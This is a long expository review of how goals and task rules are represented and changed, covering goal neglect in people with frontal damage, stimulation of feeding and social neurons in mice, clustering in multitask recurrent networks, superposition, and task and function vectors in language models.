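*The central executive component of working memory*, an earlier report by Duncan and Baddeley, describes the task. In each trial, 13 pairs of letters or numbers appeared one after another in the middle of a screen, with the two items in each pair side by side and a new pair every 0.4 seconds. People had to read the letters aloud, ignore the numbers, and watch only the side named in an instruction at the start. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appeared for 0.2 seconds. A plus meant they should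 watch the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

On half the trials the sign meant staying on the same side, so a person who ignored it would still do well on those. Duncan and Baddeley therefore scored trials in sets of four, and counted a set as passed only if the person got right at least one trial that required a switch and at least one that didn't.

Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 failed all three sets in the first block. All 15 ignored the sign, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had begun. This was not ordinary forgetting, because everyone had to explain the rule correctly before the block and repeated it correctly afterwards. Slips of paper reading MINUS and PLUS also lay to the left and right on the table throughout.

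Most people who followed the sign did so early. Sixty of the 90 passed the first set, 14 of the remaining 30 passed the second, and only one of the 16 still failing passed the third. The experimenters then had everyone repeat the rule, and after each trial they asked half of them which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. Seven of the 15 who were still failing then started to follow the sign and kept doing so. In a group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone who had failed was following the sign by the end of a third block in which the experimenter pointed out each mistake, so they had been able to do it from the start.

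Neglect was much more common among people with frontal damage. Duncan and Baddeley tested seven people with head injuries whose scans showed damage largely confined to the frontal lobes, and five failed the first block. If the patients had been no more prone to neglect than the 90 volunteers, a gap that large would occur about four times in a thousand. However, the volunteers weren't a matched control group, and a head injury can do damage that a scan misses.

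The damage also had broad effects. Neglect is associated with low scores on the Culture Fair test, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles that measures general intelligence well. Among the 41 older people, failing the first block correlated at 0.54 with errors on the test but at only 0.05 with vocabulary. The seven patients scored 11 IQ points below matched controls on the same puzzles. An injury that stops a rule from controlling behaviour therefore tends to impair problem-solving in new situations generally, so it can't show that the rule signal could have been changed on its own.

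### Weak, outweighed or crowded out

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues attribute goal neglect to weak activation. On their account, instructions give a person a set of requirements, and a frontal process has to activate each one before it can constrain behaviour. Someone can therefore remember a requirement but fail to act on it because it isn't activated enough. This fits well with the finding that reminders help. But without an independent measure of activation, the explanation comes close to restating that people neglect requirements they remember.

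Duncan and Baddeley had put more weight on competition. In their scheme, events in the environment and a person's current goals both trigger candidate goals, and the most important candidate takes control. This makes sense of the man with the scissors, since the objects in his hands prompt him to cut, and an instruction has to outweigh that prompt.

They tried to increase the competition by adding a second task for 38 people, who had to press a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. When the experimenter explained the dots first, people missed an average of 3.17 responses to the early dots in the first block. When the explanation came last, they missed 6.61, and the misses correlated much more strongly with Culture Fair errors (0.64, up from 0.12). The dots rule was identical in both cases, so how well people followed it depended on when they heard it relative to the other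 instructions. The order of instruction made no difference for the plus and minus signs, however, and Duncan and Baddeley wanted the dots result replicated because the groups were small.

In a third account, which *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* attributes to later work by Duncan and others, people translate instructions into a "task model" with limited capacity. As the instructions get longer, some drop out or receive the wrong weight. Brain scans give this some support. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* recounts that sustained activity in a set of frontal and parietal regions increases as people receive new instructions.

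People who had once obeyed the sign rarely failed again, although the task was no easier than before. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can hold in mind while performing. The difficulty is more likely in assembling the task than in carrying it out, unless practice also reduces the capacity a rule takes up. In a later review, Duncan also places the difficulty in assembly, linking neglect to the problem of dividing complex requirements into parts that one can focus on in turn. The existing scores can't cleanly separate the three accounts, because reminders should help under any of them.

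These people's brains could read out the rule well enough to state it, but their eyes still stayed on the wrong side. Their stating the rule is stronger evidence that the brain represented it than an experimenter's decoder can give. Someone who assessed their goals by asking them what the task required would have made the wrong prediction for all 15.

Neglect does not by itself show that a decodable rule failed to drive behaviour, because people stated the rule before and after the trials, not during the second or so in which they should have switched sides. Their knowledge might have been stored in connection strengths the whole time, without appearing in prefrontal firing when it was needed. Duncan and colleagues say that to the person it is as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind". Recordings during neglect could distinguish the two possibilities. If a decoder found the rule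 in the activity while the person ignored it, the rule would be present without driving behaviour. If it found nothing, decoding at the right moment would predict behaviour better than asking the person.

### Twenty chosen cells

Injury damages whichever cells it happens to hit, whereas Jennings, Kim and colleagues could choose which neurons to activate in *Interacting neural ensembles in orbitofrontal cortex for social and feeding behaviour* (2019). They worked with mice whose orbitofrontal neurons carried two added proteins, one that glowed when the cell was active and another that made the cell fire under light of a different wavelength. A lens implanted deep in the brain let them watch many cells and aim a laser at individual ones. Stanford Medicine (2019) says the purpose was to find out "which neurons actually matter for behavior".

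The researchers held the hungry mice's heads still and gave them a drop of high-calorie liquid every 30 seconds. They classified a neuron as a feeding cell if it fired significantly more in the first two seconds of drinking than in the two seconds before, and as a social cell if it became more active when a young male mouse came close. They then stimulated 20 feeding cells in each of six mice for five seconds as each drop arrived, and the mice spent more time licking.

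Aiming the laser at feeding cells in mice that lacked the light-driven protein had no effect, so the laser alone didn't cause the extra licking. In mice that had the protein, stimulating these cells didn't increase licking at an empty spout or at one that delivered saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The stimulation therefore apparently strengthened the response to food and did not simply trigger licking movements. Stimulating 20 cells that responded to neither food nor company also left licking unchanged.

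Stimulating 20 social cells did not significantly change licking over the whole session, but it reduced licking during the first two minutes (p = 0.04). This is the weaker half of the result because it rests on six mice and one early window. The window does match natural behaviour, since when a young mouse joined an adult that could drink freely, the adult's licking also fell mainly in the first two minutes, when it interacted most with the young mouse.

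Karl Deisseroth, who led the work, described the feeding and social cells to Medical Xpress (2019) as "otherwise indistinguishable". The researchers chose which cells to stimulate from their responses alone. An experimenter can therefore influence one motive selectively, without any anatomical marker, by first finding out what each of the intermingled cells responds to.

Even so, the two groups of cells overlapped. Among 3,235 neurons from 11 mice, the researchers counted 822 feeding cells, 331 social cells and 190 that responded to both. If the two responses were independent, the expected overlap would be about 84 cells when the first two counts include the 190, and about 163 when they don't. Either way, a cell that responded to food was at least as likely as any other to respond to company, as expected in a population that mixes the two.

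When Jennings and colleagues stimulated feeding cells without offering food, neighbouring cells that the laser hadn't touched also became more or less active, much as they did during real feeding. Stimulating social cells inhibited feeding cells, most strongly at the first stimulation. This inhibition may be how social contact interrupts feeding, but it means that stimulation can't raise the social signal without also changing the feeding signal. The main tests measured licking, so they don't show whether extra activity in the feeding cells makes a mouse less interested in social contact. The experiment shows that each group of cells has a causal effect on feeding, but not that the two motives are fully separable in function.

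Hunger also differs from the goal information in the monkey experiments because it is closer to a lasting aim, like the monkey's wish for liquid, than to a rule about which response earns the liquid. A region could have a separate means of control for hunger but none for the current rule.

### From chosen cells to a chosen direction

The success of Jennings and colleagues does not imply that changing a goal requires specialised cells, as a small calculation shows. Take 100 neurons, none of them specialised rule cells, that each fire at αr + βs plus a baseline, with α and β drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An experimenter picks the 20 neurons with the highest α, which average about 1.4, and raises the firing of each by one unit.

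A readout that weights every neuron by its α rises by 20 × 1.4 = 28, roughly 28% of the change of about 100 that a real switch of rule would produce. The corresponding readout for the picture, which weights every neuron by its β, shifts up or down by only about 4.5, or 4.5% of the shift that a change of picture would produce. Stimulating a chosen minority of cells therefore pushes activity approximately along the rule's direction, and it can be fairly selective in a category-free population.

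With this approximation, only about two fifths of the push, measured by squared length, points along the rule's direction. Nearly all the rest points in directions along which neither the rule nor the picture moves the activity, and its effects there are hard to predict. An exact push would also have to lower the firing of the neurons with negative weights, which a protein that only makes cells fire can't do.

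Langdon and Engel made this kind of patterned change in an artificial network, where they could alter every connection. The evidence about rules in the brain comes instead from analyses of recorded activity, which found a context signal that generalised across images, another that carried over from old colours to new, and subspaces that several tasks shared. These findings show that the rule is arranged so that it could be changed separately. The prediction that such a change would alter the animal's behaviour is still an inference. The relevant interventions in frontal cortex are injuries, which were too broad to test it, and the stimulation of feeding and social cells, which concerned motives rather than rules.

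The hidden-context task would allow a clear test, because a switch of context reverses every correct response. An experimenter could push prefrontal activity from its context 1 state to its context 2 state just before an image appears. If the signal controls behaviour, the monkey should follow the wrong set of instructions, and its accuracy should fall from about 90% to about 10%. Its expectation of liquid should also change, but only for the two images whose reward depends on the context. If the push only disrupts the prefrontal cortex, accuracy should fall towards 50%, as it should after an equally large push in a random direction.

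## Artificial networks trained on many tasks

A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network, delete any of them, change the rule signal by an exact amount and rerun the same trials, which an experimenter recording from a monkey cannot do. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on a network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2019 to perform 20 cognitive tasks.

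Yang and colleagues' network had 256 recurrent units. It received a fixation signal that turned off when it was time to respond, stimuli in two modalities (comparable to motion and colour), and 20 rule inputs, one for each task. Only one rule input was on in each trial, so these inputs specified the goal. The network responded by indicating a direction on a circle.

The network had to respond towards a stimulus in the "Go" task and away from it in the "Anti" task. In the decision tasks, it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli. Two of these were context-dependent, so the rule determined which modality counted, as it did for the monkeys that judged motion or colour. Other tasks added a delay or required the network to judge whether two stimuli matched. Training mixed all 20 tasks at random and adjusted every connection.

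### Which units each task uses

Yang and colleagues identified the tasks a unit takes part in by measuring its task variance, which is how much its activity varies across the stimuli of one task. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 for stimuli on the left and 3 for stimuli on the right during Go, but always 2 during Anti. Its task variance is 1 for Go and 0 for Anti, so it carries information about the stimulus only in Go.

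A unit that responds only to the rule, for example by firing at 5 throughout Go and 0 throughout Anti, has a task variance of zero in both tasks, so the analysis leaves it out. The measure therefore shows which units process stimuli under which rules, but not whether some units respond only to the rule.

Each unit has 20 task variances, one per task. Yang and colleagues grouped units with similar profiles and found about 15 clusters. They removed one cluster at a time by setting its outgoing connections to zero. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions about the first and second modality. Another served decisions that compared two stimuli side by side as well as decisions that compared a stimulus with a remembered one. The clusters seemed to correspond more to processes that several tasks share than to individual tasks.

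The two context-dependent tasks each had a private group of units and shared a third group. When Yang and colleagues removed the first private group, the network could no longer perform the first task, but its other tasks were intact. Removing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The two private groups inhibited each other, and the rule input for the second task inhibited the first group, so the first group was silent during the second task. Langdon and Engel inferred this kind of suppression from recordings, but in this network separate units implement it.

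Clusters also appear in networks with more biological detail. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that learned five tasks and had a shared cluster as well as clusters specialised for particular kinds of choice. But clusters don't always correspond neatly to tasks. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* tested a network of 256 spiking neurons by removing each cluster in turn and by leaving only one active. The same cluster could matter much more to a task when the stimulus came in one modality than in another.

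### Clusters that disappear with the activation function

Yang and colleagues trained 256 versions of their network to find out what produces the clusters. The most important factor was the activation function, which determines a unit's output from its total input. Two of the four functions they tried, softplus and the rectified linear function, grow without limit and never go below zero. More than 80% of the networks that used them developed more than five clusters. The other two, tanh and rectified tanh, level off at 1. Tanh can also go down to −1, while rectified tanh stops at zero. About 80% of the networks with these functions had two clusters, the fewest the method could report. The network's starting weights and the penalties on its activity mattered much less.

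Yang and colleagues couldn't explain this result. Driscoll and colleagues propose that a network keeps computations that might interfere with one another in subspaces at right angles to each other. If activity can't be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when no unit is active in both, because no term in their dot product can be negative. The network then has to use different units for these computations, at least if a penalty on activity discourages it from adding a baseline. If activity can be negative, patterns can share units and still be at right angles, for example (1, 1) and (1, −1).

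This account predicts that rectified tanh, which also never goes below zero, should produce clusters, but Yang and colleagues' networks with that function mostly didn't form them. Either it also matters that the function levels off at high inputs, or the two studies measured clustering too differently to compare directly.

The proposal also implies that tanh networks are organised in the same way, but along directions that don't line up with single units. Suppose one unit varies only in task A and another only in task B, each with a variance of 1. Yang and colleagues compared a unit's variances in two tasks with the index

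(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B),

which is 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Now rotate the activity by 45 degrees, so that one new unit carries the sum of the old two divided by √2, and the other carries their difference divided by √2. Both new units have a variance of ½ in each task, so the index is 0 for both. An analysis of single units would find no specialisation, although one direction still carries only task A and another only task B.

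### Removing directions instead of units

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this idea by removing directions. They trained networks on 11 of the 20 tasks and focused on two that share no computations, Anti and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They then searched for new axes for the network's activity, divided into three blocks. A linear readout had to be able to perform the first task from one block alone and the second task from another block alone. The third block held everything else.

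To test the division, Saha and colleagues set one task's block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back to the original units and let the network continue. Ideally, removing the first block impairs only the first task and removing the second impairs only the second, a result neuroscientists call a double dissociation. They scored each division with an index that is higher when removing a block impairs its own task and lower when it impairs the other.

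| How the search could divide the activity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of units, chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Along any set of axes at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Along axes that need not be at right angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing groups of units damaged both tasks, and a more thorough search for the best groups only raised the score to 0.08. Removing directions instead of units did separate the two tasks. A network with no specialised units can therefore still have computations that can be removed one at a time.

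The separation is weaker than in the softplus network, and these two tasks are the easiest kind of pair to separate, because nothing has to belong to both blocks. The scores also depend on how well the search worked. Axes at right angles are a special case of the more general axes in the last row, so a perfect search for the highest index would have done at least as well with the general axes. In the softplus network, this search did worse with them. Saha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about networks trained on a version of the motion-and-colour task, whose two halves share some parts.

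These experiments remove the network's ability to perform a task. Switching its goal is a different intervention, because the network must remain able to perform both tasks and change which one it performs.

### Arithmetic on the rule inputs

Yang and colleagues switched goals by giving the network combinations of rule inputs that it had never received in training. The delayed Anti task requires the network to remember a stimulus and then respond away from it. To elicit this task, they set the rule inputs for Anti and delayed Go to +1 and the one for Go to −1. The network performed delayed Anti well. It failed with several other combinations, including Anti plus delayed Go without subtracting Go.

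The network's activity shows why this could work. For each task, Yang and colleagues averaged the activity at the end of the stimulus over all stimuli to get one point. Adding a delay shifted the point in nearly the same way from Go to delayed Go as from Anti to delayed Anti, so the four tasks formed roughly a parallelogram, like the rule and the picture in the square code.

The method also worked for the context-dependent tasks but not for the matching tasks. These required the network to respond to either matches or non-matches, and a match meant either the same direction or the same category. Combining the rule inputs of three matching tasks did not produce the fourth. The same network can therefore recombine parts of a goal for some tasks but not for others.

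### Motifs, lesions and a goal in 256 numbers

Driscoll and colleagues studied networks trained on 15 similar tasks and looked for parts that the tasks share, which they call dynamical motifs. A motif is a pattern in how activity changes over time that performs one particular computation, such as holding a direction in memory. They located each motif by its fixed points. The networks store a direction on a ring of these points, whereas the fixed points in the network that Mante and colleagues analysed lay along a line.

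Researchers tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing the rule input from one task's value to the other's in steps of 5% and tracking the fixed points. If the points move smoothly and stay equally stable, the tasks probably use the same motif. In a network trained on two memory tasks, one requiring a response towards the stimulus and the other away from it, the rule sent the activity to different places while the stimulus was on. Both tasks then used the same ring to remember the response direction. At response time, the ring rotated into a direction that the output could read.

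Other pairs of tasks had no motif in common. When the rule input was halfway between those for the two tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. This test is better at detecting a shared motif than at ruling one out, because the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another path between the two rule inputs. Networks nearly ten times larger and without noise still shared motifs, so the sharing was not caused by a shortage of units.

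Driscoll and colleagues then removed clusters of units in six example lesions. Removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only the tasks that involved a delayed response. In those tasks, activity during the stimulus barely changed, but the ring no longer turned towards the output afterwards. Removing the cluster for responding away from a stimulus hardly affected the tasks that required responding towards it. These examples show that lesions can be this selective, but not how often they are. All six come from one softplus network, the cutoff that divided the units into clusters was arbitrary, and the researchers had to merge neighbouring clusters in two of the examples.

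Learning a new task is a stronger test of whether a goal is separate from the skills it uses. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except one, which required remembering a stimulus and then responding away from it. They then froze every existing connection and trained only the new task's rule input, which has one connection to each unit, and the network learned the task. In a network of 256 units, the new goal amounts to 256 numbers, while the 65,536 connections among the units stay the same. Performance on the old tasks can't deteriorate, because nothing they use has changed.

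Networks trained on only two tasks learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all the others, provided the two tasks together contained the necessary motifs. Here the two were a memory task and a task with a response away from the stimulus. Networks that had not been trained to respond away from a stimulus learned slowly and less reliably, and networks without any prior training were slower still or failed completely. Tasks with unusual motifs, such as responding immediately when two stimuli matched, were harder to learn in this way than by training the whole network.

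A goal can therefore be separate from the rest of the network at its input, if the network already has the skills the goal requires. But the designers built in this separation by giving each rule its own input line, as Mante and colleagues had. The rule input stayed on throughout the trial, so the network did not need to work out its goal or remember it, whereas a network that infers its goal from its own mistakes has no such input.

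### Why several tasks produce the abstract format

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, offer a reason why a network would develop a readout that carries over to new conditions. They describe each stimulus by D hidden variables, usually five, as colour and shape describe a berry. An input stage scrambles these variables into sparse activity with about 190 dimensions. A linear decoder can learn almost any classification from this activity, but what it learns in one half of the range of stimuli doesn't carry over to the other half. A network without feedback connections then learns P yes-or-no tasks at once, each of which divides the space of hidden variables with a randomly placed flat boundary.

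Let x be the values of the hidden variables for one stimulus, and let each row of a table A hold one task's weights on them. The correct answers are then sign(Ax), a list of P values that are each +1 or −1. If the network's last layer has activity r(x) and its output weights are W, training tries to minimise

½ Σ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]²,

summed over the tasks. The output can only take weighted sums of r(x), so the last layer must already contain the answers in a form that a linear decoder can read. Backpropagation achieves this by strengthening a part of r(x) that has as many dimensions as the set of correct answers.

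Ten tasks give ten answers per stimulus, but all ten depend on the same five variables, so the answers fill only about five dimensions. In general, the answers to P tasks that depend on D variables fill about min(P, D) dimensions. When there are at least as many tasks as variables, a D-dimensional layout of the variables comes to dominate the layer. A boundary that is correct in one part of such a layout stays correct when extended to the rest.

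The network could have solved its tasks without the abstract format, since a linear decoder could already perform them from the scrambled input. The format still emerged when the layers were as wide as the input, so nothing forced the network to compress the input. The argument is approximate because taking signs adds some dimensions, and the format was weaker when there were fewer hidden variables.

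With one task, the activity collapsed onto a single direction, much as the monkeys that learned one exclusive-or rule lost the signals for colour and shape. With five variables, readouts generalized to new conditions with more than 90% accuracy once the network had learned eight tasks. When each task applied to only part of the stimulus range, like a rule that holds in one context, the network needed 14 tasks. Networks trained by reward instead of correct answers reached a similar result after about ten tasks, although they failed to learn some of them.

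The abstract format did not emerge when the network learned only arbitrary tasks. Johnston and Fusi created these tasks by dividing the stimulus space into a grid and randomly assigning yes or no to each cell. Knowing the answers to one such task is almost no help in predicting the answers to another, so P tasks need about P dimensions and share no common layout. But a network that learned 15 ordinary tasks together with 45 arbitrary ones still developed a strongly abstract format.

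A small calculation shows how ordinary tasks can outweigh arbitrary ones. Code the rule r and the picture s as +1 or −1. Suppose the last layer simply holds the answers to m tasks that depend on the rule, m tasks that depend on the picture, and one that depends on their exclusive-or, r × s. The cosine between the changes that switching the rule produces for the two pictures is

(m − 1) / (m + 1).

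This is 0 when m is 1, 0.5 when m is 3, and 0.8 when m is 9. A value of 0 means that nothing carries over between pictures. Tasks that depend on the same variable reinforce one direction, while each arbitrary task adds its own direction.

Johnston and Fusi point out that the abstract format in these networks does not require any unit to encode a single variable, so the format depends on directions in the activity of many units. However, their networks have no goal signal. They answer every task at once through separate outputs, and the variables that become abstract are properties of the stimulus. The argument applies to a goal only if several answers depend on the current context, as they did in the networks that Bernardi and colleagues trained on the hidden-context task.

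### When random mixing is enough

A network may need groups of units if a rule changes how it must respond to the same stimulus. In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) studied networks with simplified connections whose activity they could describe with a few variables. Networks with a fully random population structure could perform various tasks if their activity had enough dimensions, but flexible mappings from input to output required several groups of units that differed in their connections.

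They attribute this to changes in gain, which is how strongly a unit responds to a given change in its input. Suppose 100 units pass motion and colour evidence to a decision, and the rule can only switch units on or off. If 50 of them each add 1 to the motion effect and the other 50 each add 1 to the colour effect, silencing the second group leaves a motion effect of 50 and a colour effect of zero. If all 100 add 0.5 to each effect, silencing any 50 leaves 25 of both, so the rule weakens the evidence without selecting any of it. A random population behaves like the second case, because the rule's effect on a unit is unrelated to the kind of evidence the unit passes on.

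This seems to conflict with the tanh networks, which switched between contexts without clear clusters of units. The two findings may be compatible, because Dubreuil and colleagues group units by their connections, whereas task variance measures activity. A unit that mostly passes on motion evidence also receives signals from many other units, so its activity can vary just as much during colour judgements as during motion judgements. Rotating the activity space does not affect how well a linear decoder can read it, but it does change what the network computes, because each unit applies its activation function to its own input. A goal signal can therefore be readable only from the combined activity of many units, even if the rule acts by changing the gain of particular ones.

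Johnston and Fusi likewise link context-dependent tasks to modular representations in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*. Their earlier networks, which had no changing context, did not need specialised units.

### Learning tasks one after another

Yang and colleagues' clustered networks all learned their tasks in random order, whereas an adult animal usually learns one task at a time. An ordinary network trained on tasks in sequence tends to lose the ability to perform the earlier ones, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty for changing connections that had been important to those tasks.

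Networks that learned in sequence without the penalty had many units that served only one of the two context-dependent tasks. In networks trained with the penalty, most units served both about equally. Yang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they applied their index to the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues. They suggest that specialised groups arise for processes the brain uses all the time, perhaps through evolution and early development, whereas adults learn new tasks by adapting circuits that must still perform old ones.

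If this is right, how entangled a goal is at the unit level depends partly on the order in which the network learned its tasks. But the match with the monkeys is only suggestive, because noise in recordings also makes neurons look mixed. For example, a neuron with a true variance of 1 in one task and 0 in the other has an index of 1. If noise adds 1 to both variances, the index falls to (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or about 0.33. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by merging the experiment's 36 conditions into four. Tanh networks also have mostly mixed units even when they learn all their tasks together, so we can't conclude from the mixture alone that the order of training caused it.

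## Superposition and task vectors in language models

Unlike the small recurrent networks, a large language model has no separate input for the rule. It reads text cut into short pieces called tokens and predicts the next token, so it can only infer the task from the text. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and continues with "Yellow". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the examples change what the model does without changing any of its connections. The goal information here is the rule that the examples demonstrate.

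Researchers can look for that rule in the model's activations, the values its units take while it processes a token. Like the neuroscientists, they find most of these units hard to label.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

AI researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that represents some feature of Python code and some feature of romance novels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with what neuroscientists call "mixed selectivity", and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also compares the two. The comparison is reasonable as a description of single neurons, but it doesn't explain why they respond this way.

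One possible reason is a rotation. In the three-neuron example, n1 and n2 represent only two features, the rule and the picture. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions in activity space are at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the same arrangement and point out that such a rotation loses no information.

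In superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space with 1,000 axes has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder can recover the value of every feature to a chosen accuracy. Without this requirement, any number of directions in a layer could count as a representation.

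*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. Two neurons represent red as (1, 0), green as (−½, √3/2) and blue as (−½, −√3/2), three directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lies at (⅓, 0). A salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue produces the same activations, because 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓ and the green and blue contributions to the second neuron cancel. If no more than two of the three colours are ever present together, the salmon pink never occurs and every point corresponds to one colour. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any time.

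| | Do single neurons respond to several features? | Do feature directions overlap? | Are there more features than neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed selectivity | Yes, by definition | Possibly | Possibly |
| Rotation | Yes | No | No |
| Superposition | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The last row includes "usually" because some neurons may still respond to a single feature when a network is in superposition (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*).

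The prefrontal recordings establish mixed selectivity but do not by themselves show superposition. In the recognition and recall tasks, Rigotti and colleagues had 237 neurons and 24 conditions. Even if each condition counts as a separate feature, 24 directions fit among 237 neurons without overlap. Neuroscientists also argue that nonlinear mixing helps by spreading a few variables over many dimensions, so that a simple decoder can separate their combinations, whereas superposition represents many features in few dimensions. The recordings can't rule superposition out either, because the prefrontal cortex presumably represents far more than the two or three variables an experimenter tracks, and nobody has counted how many.

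Researchers have not settled whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which proposed this explanation, argues that superposition probably occurs in real networks, but calls its findings on geometry and learning "much more uncertain". Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition, from rotation, and from redundancy left by noise in training.

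### What overlap does to a push

Overlap makes a goal harder to change on its own. Suppose every feature direction has length one. The overlap of two directions is then their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide, and we read a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with its direction. Suppose that the direction for a task overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for "this text is in French". If a researcher pushes the activity by 5 along the task direction, the reading for French rises by

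5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

although the text is no more French than before. Researchers call this interference. In the square code the same push would leave the other reading alone, because the overlap there is zero.

A half-unit change may do no harm. If the next unit fires only when the reading exceeds 1, the change won't make it fire unless other features push the total past 1. The harm therefore depends on how many features are active and how large the overlaps are.

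A classical bound that Shi and colleagues review gives a minimum for the overlaps. For d directions in m dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square over all pairs) is at least

√((d − m) / (m (d − 1))).

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two feature directions is about 0.03. If 100 other features are active with a value of 1, and their overlaps are positive and negative at random, they change the reading of a feature by roughly √100 × 0.03 = 0.3, so a threshold can still separate 0 from 1. If all the other features were active at once, the change would be about 3, which is too large for a threshold to tell them apart.

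A researcher can cancel a known side effect. In the example with French, pushing along the task direction minus 0.1 times the French direction leaves the French reading unchanged, and the task reading still rises by 0.99 for every unit of push. The same correction works for several features at once. It can't work for all of them when the other features outnumber the dimensions, because their directions then generally fill the whole space, so no direction is at right angles to all of them and every push changes at least one other reading. If a goal is in superposition with thousands of other features, adding a vector can therefore change the goal alone only approximately. The approximation is good if later units don't respond to the small changes in the other features.

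Superposition also makes the choice of decoder more important. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one axis, and one adds 1 to the activity while the other subtracts 1. A plain weighted sum can explain at most half the variance of either feature. A decoder with a threshold gets both right except when they occur together and cancel, which is rare if the features are sparse. The decoders in the prefrontal studies have a threshold, but some linear probes of language models don't, so a low score from one of those probes is poor evidence that a feature is missing.

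All of this assumes that features combine by addition, and there is some direct evidence that they do. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image-recognition network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activity for a picture of both. However, they checked only about ten such sets of images, and the network was not a language model.

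### Extracting a task and inserting it elsewhere

Two groups reported in October 2023 that they could extract the activity representing a task while a language model processed one text and insert it while the model processed another. These experiments are the closest parallel in language models to decoding a rule from prefrontal neurons, and they go further because both groups changed the activity and observed how the model's behavior changed.

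Hendel and colleagues studied the arrow at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. A language model updates a list of numbers for each token at each layer, and the arrow's list at some middle layer might hold the rule. But it might also hold information about the word before the arrow, called the query. They therefore replaced the real query with an unrelated one, such as "Plum", ran the model on the examples, and saved the arrow's numbers at that layer. This saved list is the task vector. They then ran the model on a new query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's numbers at the same layer with the task vector. In this second run, any information about the rule had to come from the vector.

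The researchers tried 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word or naming a country's capital. With the task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached when they could see the examples. With neither examples nor a vector, they answered 10 to 20% of the queries correctly. The best layer was a middle one and was about the same in models of different sizes.

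In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the model with examples of one task while inserting the vector for another.

| Task shown in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the shown task, no vector | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

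The model's output mostly matched the vector's task rather than the examples in its prompt. The experiment resembles pushing a monkey's prefrontal activity into the state for the other context, which none of the prefrontal studies of rules did.

The intervention is cruder than adding a vector in the square code, though, because Hendel and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the arrow token. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule has its own subspace there. The query survived because the model keeps it at a different token, where later layers can still read it. The separation between the rule and the input thus comes partly from their positions in the text, and a population of prefrontal neurons has no equivalent.

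Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry the task among its attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated a task. They then tested each head by running the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, so that no rule connected inputs to outputs, and replacing that head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head carried information about the task.

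In GPT-J, the function vector for a task is the sum of ten attention heads' average outputs on that task. These ten, out of 448, had the largest effect across tasks. Adding the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers made the model perform the task without examples.

| Model | Input | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
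| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures are averages over six tasks and count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. A score of 83.8% therefore means that the vector restored most of what the examples provide, though the model's overall accuracy could be lower. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they included the other queries. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. After the words "The word 'x' means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

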